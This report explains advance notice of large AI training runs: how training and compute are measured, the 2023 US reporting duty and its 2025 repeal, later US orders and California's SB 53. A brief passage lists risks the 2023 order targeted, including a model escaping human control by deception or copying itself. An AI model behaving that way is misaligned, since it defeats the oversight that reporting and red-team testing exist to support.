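# Advance notice of large AI training runs, and whether it lets a government stop them

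## What would a government be told before a training run, and what is the notice for?

Advance notice of a training run is a report in which an AI developer tells a government that it plans to train a very large AI model, or is already training one. The United States introduced a requirement to give notice by executive order in 2023 and ended it in 2025. The European Union has one in force under its AI Act. After filing the notice, the developer can carry on without waiting for permission. Whether the government could still stop the work depends partly on the law and partly on how developers train models.

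### What happens in a training run

An AI model covered by these rules consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. A training run is a single continuous or planned computing process that produces or substantially changes a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that was to collect the American reports, proposed a looser definition in the Federal Register (2024): "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power".

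Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, train them on computing clusters. A cluster is a set of specialised chips (usually GPUs, which do many calculations at once) connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such clusters. By July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

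Frontier companies publish little about the stages of their training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from a university group in Abu Dhabi, describes the group's own stages in detail, and the outline is typical. The first and largest phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The group's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A shorter middle phase used about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. Then came post-training, which shapes the model for particular kinds of work. For this the group relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The group trained five specialist versions this way, merged them into one model, and finished with a round of training on worked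 demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

Pretraining still uses most of the computing in the cases that developers have documented. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, attributes roughly 235,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours to pretraining and 4,000 to post-training. But the balance may be changing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used around 20 per cent of the computing for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. If that becomes normal, a notice about pretraining will describe less of what makes the finished model capable.

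During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model from which training can resume. Developers need checkpoints because large clusters fail often. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and a single faulty chip can halt the whole job. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which describes training on a US government supercomputer, notes that checkpoints also let a team resume a run when it has the machine only some of the time.

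A government can order a pause without destroying months of work, because the developer can restart from the last good checkpoint, though it would still pay for the idle chips. But switching off the cluster does not delete the model. Each checkpoint is a model that someone can run, even if training is unfinished. The Abu Dhabi group released 380 of them to the public.

### Counting the operations

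Laws measure the size of a run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers carry out in training. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second is a different measure, the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the 2023 US order, in the same time would take more than half a million such chips.

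The usual estimate of training compute needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

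The largest K2-Horizon model is of that type. It has 379 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active at a time, so its pretraining comes to

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU duty begins. Someone who put in all 379 billion parameters by mistake would get 3.4 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was well over the line.

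The formula is crude but gives good results. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. Developers still use the formula. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same factor of six and leaves out a component that accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the total. Reinforcement learning takes more operations per token because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass for generating each attempt and another for comparing it with a reference copy of the model. Each pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from six to about ten.

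A second method estimates the same total from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of top speed that the cluster achieves. Erben and colleagues put that share between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. An H100's top speed is close to 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough for an official to notice a wildly false declaration, but not a modestly false one near the threshold.

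### Why the trigger is compute

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. Operations are used because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, not because they are dangerous in themselves. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have every reason to do this calculation anyway, since a run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A government would prefer to know the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, but there is no model to test yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release.

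Developers forecast how a model will perform before they train it at full size. The K2-Horizon group, for example, chose its mix of training data partly on benchmark scores that it predicted for the full-size model from smaller experiments. But on the evidence that Erben and colleagues review, compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well and performance on any single task badly. A government worried about one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, would therefore need the less reliable kind of forecast.

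Compute is therefore an indirect measure of risk. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler support thresholds, but they accept that none of these links is tight and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that the choice of safety measures should generally wait for later tests. I think they are right, so a notice that a run will cross the threshold justifies asking questions but is only weak grounds for stopping the run.

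There is also disagreement about what the total should include. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, arguing that later phases were small and that developers repeat them too often to measure each time. The 2025 study for the Commission, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. The choice matters because post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

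A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, because the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines a threshold that moves with the field, covering for instance every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. This would cover fewer models than a fixed threshold, but a developer planning a run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run began.

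### What the notice would contain

Shortly before pretraining, when a developer has committed its machines, it knows a good deal about the run. Erben and colleagues list what it could hand over at that point:

- the number and type of chips for each phase
- the efficiency it expects from them
- its estimate of total compute, with the assumptions behind it
- the shortest and longest durations it has planned for
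- a timetable with milestones and an expected finish

An official could use this to check the compute estimate and to know when a new model is due. It contains no test results for the model, and Erben and colleagues concede that information from this stage may have limited value for assessing risk. One partial remedy they mention is to have the developer predict how the model will score on specified tests. Badly wrong predictions would show that the developer does not understand what it is building, but only after the training has happened.

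The purpose of the notice depends on what the government plans to do next. If it wants to test the finished model, the notice gives it time to prepare. If assembling evaluators and equipment takes four weeks, for example, the notice has to arrive at least four weeks before training ends. Erben and colleagues have a similar purpose in mind when they recommend a first notice before training, a fuller one when training is complete and another when the model is final. A government that wants to be able to prevent the training needs much more from the notice, and it also needs legal powers that the notice does not give it.

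### From notice to stop order

Four legal instruments are available, and they differ most in what happens when the government does nothing.

| Instrument | What it does | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer reports a run that it plans or has under way | The run goes ahead |
| Notice with a waiting period | The developer reports, and may not begin until a fixed time has passed | The run goes ahead once the time is up |
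| Licence to train | The developer may not start a covered run without official permission | The run does not start |
| Stop order | The government issues a legally binding instruction to suspend or restrict training, release or internal use of a model | Training, release and use continue |

These powers are listed from the lightest interference to the heaviest, but a licence and a stop order also differ in who has to justify the outcome. A licence requires the developer to make its case before it may begin, while a stop order requires the government to act, usually against a company that has already spent heavily, and to be able to defend its decision. A waiting period is of little use unless officials also have the power to object at the end of it.

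Belfield proposes that governments move up this scale gradually. Developers would first give notice of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He adds that a run that breaks the rules, including the rule on notice, should be halted. A duty to notify does not automatically lead to the later steps.

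For a notice to end in a halt, several conditions have to hold:

1. **The duty applies to the run.** A run below the threshold, or one that the law counts in a way that keeps it below, produces no notice.
2. **The notice comes early enough.** Officials need time to read it, ask questions and reach a decision while there is still something to prevent.
3. **There are grounds to object.** A chip count and a compute estimate show that a run is large. Someone has to be able to say why this one should not go on.
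4. **Someone has the power to order a stop.** A regulator that can only request information has to rely on the developer's agreement.
5. **The government can discover a run that nobody reported.** Otherwise the duty binds only the developers willing to comply with it.

The following sections set out what American and European law have required, and then test these conditions.

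## What did the 2023 US order make companies report?

The US duty to give notice came from Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In section 4.2(a), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to begin requiring reports from AI developers within 90 days. In section 4.2(b), he set thresholds to apply until Commerce chose its own. An executive order instructs government departments, so this one did not bind developers directly. Their duty began only when Commerce used a legal power to demand the information.

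### Who had to report, and what about

Section 4.2(a) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. This made it an advance notice rule, because a company had to report its plans even if it had no model yet. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Nobody can be sure before training that a model will meet this definition, so in practice coverage had to depend on the compute thresholds.

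These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- any training or development under way or planned, including the physical and digital security around the training process
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- how any model they had developed performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make it safer

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

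Only the item on training covered future plans, so when a company first declared a plan, Commerce would have learned about the plan and its security but not what the model could do.

The order also did not explicitly require companies to report the expected compute, the start date or the finish date, all of which a developer knows by then. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a reprinted news story, and Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) both inaccurately described a duty to report the computing power used and the ownership of data. Section 4.2(a) covers the ownership of weights, and it mentions computing power only for clusters. However, the order's phrase "any ongoing or planned activities" was broad enough for Commerce to ask about dates and compute.

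A separate duty to report computing clusters applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

### The interim thresholds

Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, section 4.2(b) applied the duty to:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
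- a cluster in a single data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a top speed of 10^20 operations a second for AI training

The general threshold was set just above the computation used to train the models of the day. According to a news story reprinted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the Congressional Research Service thought 10^26 operations was slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so a hundred H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would cross it in roughly 29 days. Many organisations that could not train a frontier model can get a hundred chips.

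The reporting threshold for clusters was consistent with the general threshold for models. Around 100,000 H100s have a combined top speed of 10^20 operations a second, so the clusters companies had to report were those that could train a reportable model within about a month.

The order has a drafting flaw that affects advance notice. Section 4.2(a) applies to companies that intend to develop a model and to activities they have only planned. Section 4.2(b) then limits the interim duty to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this means companies don't have to report a planned run until training has passed that threshold. Commerce evidently read it differently, since its later survey went to companies with plans as well as to those with models. But a developer that wanted to say nothing until the run was over could have cited this wording.

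### Why the Defense Production Act

No American statute required developers to report training runs, so the president relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct private industry towards military needs. One provision lets the president obtain information, demand reports and inspect premises as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. That includes gathering information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS.

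BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and more capable models could improve all of these products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable enough for military products and secure enough to withstand attack. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that an enemy might exploit.

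BIS also said the government might use the answers to stimulate the development of models, support particular kinds of model, invest in the industrial base, or make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were in place. It did not list stopping a training run. A government that demands information because it needs more and better AI is in an awkward position if it then wants to use that information to stop some AI from being developed.

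Critics thought the justification was a pretext. Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepted that the wording on reports is broad. But the president may use it only to enforce or administer the Act, which she argued exists to secure supplies of critical goods. Past presidents used the Act for minerals, the Trans-Alaska pipeline, vaccines and ventilators. AI is not in short supply, and the information seemed to her more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything. She thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress before they claim powers of great economic or political significance.

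Mehra relies heavily on the order's language about bias, disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence. Section 4.2(a) contains none of that language, and its tests concern matters such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. She quotes the words on industry studies but barely discusses them, although they are the government's best argument and do not depend on a shortage. The burden was not obviously of great economic significance either. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours of work a year for all the companies together, which is $2 million even at $400 an hour. Mehra also thought courts might uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the president tied it to threats from foreign adversaries, so she objected at least partly to the reasons given, and less to disclosure itself.

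The government presented the reporting duty as routine. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the head of the bureau, said the reports would build on its "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". BIS planned to add the duty to its existing regulations on such surveys and to run it under a paperwork approval that it already held. Most surveys under that approval cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending. Questions about weapons-related test results, repeated every quarter with no end date, are quite different. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the proposed rule as enabling "ongoing, established oversight", a fair description of the rule but not one that would fit a survey.

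On the text alone, the government probably had the stronger argument about collecting information. But the more firmly BIS insisted that it was only conducting a survey, the less the same legal basis could support an order to stop training.

### The January 2024 survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the data collection at Stanford University on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. She did not say what the government might do with the information. BIS issued the survey the same day. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed using DPA powers to compel reports as one of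 the order's completed tasks.

Little else about the survey is public. In the proposed rule, BIS described it as a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. In its press release, BIS called it a "pilot survey". It did not name the companies or give their number in either document. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024, but this was an estimate of how many would fall under the later rule, not a count of how many received the survey.

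The best evidence of what the survey asked comes from a trade association's complaints about it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked BIS to revise the survey's list of benchmarks for general performance and its questions on dangerous capabilities. It also wanted BIS to put less emphasis on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment, and to recognise that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit to release. So BIS seems to have asked companies when they would pause and what part outsiders played in that decision. Those questions are useful to a government trying to judge whether it will ever need to step in, though the answers would describe the companies' own intentions.

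The answers are secret because the DPA forbids publishing them unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company declared a planned run, how far ahead it did so, or whether an official reacted. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the policy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for records explaining why the administration had used the DPA. It happened to file on the day the survey went out. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) says that Commerce had not replied to a request made in November. The suit did not ask a court to rule on the survey.

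### Did any run cross the line?

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If no developer used more than 10^26 operations to train a model in that time, the general reporting threshold never applied to an actual training run.

BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", a statement that did not cover training runs in progress. In July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The order remained in force for another six months.

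Grok 3 is the model most likely to have crossed 10^26 operations in training while the order was in force. xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after the rescission. Leading runs usually take two to four months, and testing takes more time afterwards, so most of the training almost certainly happened under the order. If xAI used the whole cluster for three months at 40 per cent of top speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A third of that computation would still have reached the threshold. This is an estimate of what the hardware could do, not a measurement of what xAI did with it. Even so, Grok 3 probably crossed the threshold under the order, so it is unsafe to claim that no run did.

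BIS may well have received no advance report of the largest run of the period. The January survey went out months before xAI had that cluster. The president wanted reports "on an ongoing basis", but the survey is the only collection of reports from developers that BIS described in its proposal. The rule that would have made companies update their answers was still a proposal when the order ended.

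### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The proposal would have turned a one-time survey into an ongoing reporting duty for "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

A company would have to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired or developed a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. This removed the difficulty with "was trained", because the duty now applied to the run and to the plan for it. The duty also did not depend on dangerous capabilities, so a developer could not avoid reporting by arguing that its model would be harmless. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which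 is the convention behind the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. Biological models above 10^23 operations were to have a separate survey.

The procedure had fixed deadlines for the company:

| What the company had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Email BIS a notice of its covered activities, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the questions that BIS sent in reply | Within 30 days of receiving them |
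| Correct a notice or answer that BIS found incomplete | Within 14 days |
| Answer any further questions to clarify its replies | Within 7 days, unless BIS gave it longer |
| Confirm that it had nothing to report, if that was so | Every quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice |

A notice due on 15 April, for example, had to cover everything planned up to 15 October. The notice could be very short, because it only had to identify the activity. Companies would give the details in their answers to BIS's questions, which had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a) and could cover anything else about safety, reliability or national security. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions or reading the answers, and it did not have to reach any conclusion about them.

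BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. The machines no longer had to be in one data centre, so a developer could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. The top speed needed to qualify was still 10^20 operations a second, but it was now to be measured "without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets some chips skip part of the arithmetic, and manufacturers can quote much higher speeds by assuming its use. Leaving it out gives a more realistic figure, but a cluster then needs more chips to qualify.

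### What the public comments asked for

The proposal drew only 50 comments, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Business groups mainly objected to the frequency of the reports. If 15 companies shared the estimated 5,000 hours a year equally, each would spend about 333 hours. SIIA said its members expected reporting to take longer, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the same of its members in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). The Chamber added that a company's computing, modelling, testing, business and legal teams would have to work together on every report. It wanted one report a year, and SIIA would have accepted two.

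Annual reporting would have weakened the notice more than any other proposed change. If a company reported once a year on its plans for the next six months, a three-month run that began in the seventh month would end before the company had to report it. Reporting twice a year would cover the whole year, though a plan made just after one report could stay unreported for almost six months.

Both groups also worried about secrecy. The Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be exempt, and objected to sending them by email. It noted that emailing an encrypted file and then emailing the password gives little protection once an intruder has access to the inbox. This complaint is reasonable, because a file describing every frontier developer's plans and security measures would be valuable to a foreign intelligence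 service.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. ITIF preferred to start from what a model can do, as draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute did. Capabilities would be a better guide to risk, but they are hard to use for a duty that applies before there is a model to assess.

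Other groups thought the proposed quarterly reporting was too slow. Chaudhry (2024) noted in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that an important development could happen within days, between two reports. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, he wanted companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them. He also asked for raw test data instead of averages, since a single bad result can matter more than the mean, and a confidential way for employees to contradict their employer's report. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed reports outside the quarterly schedule too. Either kind of extra report would have helped officials notice trouble in the middle of a run, when the original notice was already out of date.

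The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of the DPA. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported the rule but warned that reporting does not guarantee responsible conduct, because companies may still rush to build and release models.

### No waiting period and no power to refuse

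Section 4.2(a) required companies to provide "information, reports, or records". Neither it nor the proposed rule made them wait after reporting, or gave Commerce the power to approve a run, attach conditions to it or forbid it. A company that gave notice on 15 April of a run planned for May could start in May, even if BIS had not yet sent questions or the company had not yet answered them. Hinckley Allen warned of civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply, but a company complied with the rule by reporting fully and on time, whatever it went on to train.

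Section 4.2(c) of the order told Commerce to propose a ban on foreign firms reselling American cloud services unless those firms reported their foreign customers' large training runs. The firms would have had to report the runs, but not get approval for them. The president relied on a different law for this section, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and placed no similar condition on American developers.

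*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggested that the reports could lead to restrictions by giving the government advance notice of activities whose results it might want to keep from China. This was plausible because BIS also administers export controls. But export controls restrict where a technology may go, so an American company could still have trained the model in the United States.

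## What replaced the US duty after January 2025?

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. The federal government now relies on what developers choose to share, mostly about models that already exist. California and New York have their own disclosure laws.

### How the duty ended

Trump revoked the AI order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. The AI order appears between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the list as a whole by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

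Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later. Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and called the requirements burdensome. The word "burdensome" fits the reporting duty poorly, given BIS's low estimate of the work involved, but Biden's order contained many other instructions.

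The fact sheet wrongly says that the second order revoked Biden's order. The second order, Executive Order 14179, refers to Biden's order as already revoked, and Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House that the first order had revoked it. The second order required three presidential advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so, and offer every available exemption in the meantime.

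BIS had little to undo because its proposed rule on quarterly reports never became final and so never bound anyone. In early 2026, FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, still listed the rule as a proposal with no effective date. That listing is weak evidence about whether BIS formally withdrew the rule, but a withdrawal would not have changed what developers had to do.

BIS already had the answers that companies gave to the January 2024 survey, and neither of Trump's orders required Commerce to return or destroy them. The answers also stayed secret, because the DPA's secrecy rule did not depend on Biden's order.

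BIS also kept its power to conduct mandatory surveys, because the older order that delegated it is not among the 78 revoked items. In principle, BIS could survey developers again without a new executive order, but only while the DPA was in force, and doing so would go against the president's policy.

### The law underneath keeps expiring

Most of the DPA's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that are exempt from this rule, and the section on demanding information is not one of them. Since the revocation the date has moved three times:

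| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The powers lapsed |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress set this date in November 2025, after the lapse |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress set this date in a second law before the January deadline |
| 11 December 2026 | Congress set this date in a stopgap spending act, signed in early September 2026 |

The last extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of one part of the stopgap act. The act passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension evidently took effect, because the administration was still using the DPA in October. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million under the DPA on petrol and diesel production.

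A longer renewal is before Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that the bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. It would also limit the president's power to make companies put government contracts first, allowing it only in a declared emergency or natural disaster. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

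The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* told contractors that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act. By the same reasoning, BIS could not have relied on the Act to issue a new mandatory survey. If Biden's order had survived and BIS had made its rule final, companies would have owed a quarterly notice on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the lapse. A developer would have had a respectable legal argument for not sending it, and a gap of several weeks is long enough for a training run to start without the government's knowledge.

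### What an executive order can support

The episode shows that a reporting duty created by executive order can be much harder to set up than to revoke. Biden's administration took almost three months to send out a survey and more than ten to propose a lasting rule, which was still unfinished when he left office. Trump revoked the order with one line in a list of revoked orders. He did not have to consult anyone, answer the public comments or show that the reports had been useless.

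A final rule would have been harder to remove, because agencies normally have to propose a repeal, take comments and explain their reasons. This is presumably why Trump told them to act "consistent with applicable law". But the process would have delayed repeal by only some months, and a new administration that disliked the rule could also have stopped enforcing it. Congress would have had to approve a repeal only if it had created the duty by statute.

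The executive route still has the advantage of needing no new law, so a future president could restore the duty as quickly as Biden created it. But it cannot provide continuity, which advance notice depends on more than most duties do. Officials learn what an ordinary declaration looks like by reading several from the same company, and a developer has to build a reporting process before a run begins. If the duty may disappear at the next election, neither officials nor developers have much reason to put effort into it.

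### What developers may now share with Washington

Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, but Section 3 deals with frontier models.

One is a classified set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

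- ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences

Coverage therefore depends on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute, so there is nothing to test until training has begun. The words "under development" leave room for a developer to submit a checkpoint halfway through a run. Developers cannot work out in advance whether the order will cover a planned model, particularly when the tests are secret. The tests also cover a narrower range of concerns than those behind the 2023 order, which included biological weapons.

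The order describes at most 30 days of access. If a developer finishes pretraining on 31 March, spends April and May on post-training and its own tests, and gives trusted partners the model on 15 June, the full 30 days of access would begin on 16 May, more than six weeks after pretraining ended. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version set the period at 30 days. Because the period is tied to a release, it might never begin for a company that keeps a model for its own use.

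In section 3(c), Trump ruled out reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering the development or release of models. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden's order did not require permission to train either, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The clause does not forbid Congress from creating a licensing requirement, and it leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. It also does not mention compulsory notice. Nothing in the section creates a duty to give notice, but a president who wanted one would not have to remove this clause first.

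Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses the institutions behind it, namely the NSA's tests and a government-managed review period. This reading is fair, because if Congress later made testing compulsory, officials would already have tests and some experience of using them. Until then, developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

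Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, which meant a deadline of 1 August according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government has not published the framework that followed in August, so outsiders cannot check whether it asks developers for anything earlier than the order describes, such as a schedule of planned runs.

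On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms do not include telling officials about planned training runs. An auditor with good access might well learn of a run before it starts, but the auditor's role is to check the company's controls.

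### What the states require

The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. The White House says a December 2025 order is meant to protect developers from "varying State laws". California had already passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 comes close to covering planned runs. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore fall under the law on the first day of a run, but the law does not require it to tell the state that the run has begun.

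The information developers must publish is either general or comes later than advance notice of a training run would. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework may show how the company would decide whether to continue with a dangerous model, but it need not mention any particular training run. Every developer covered by the law must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model.

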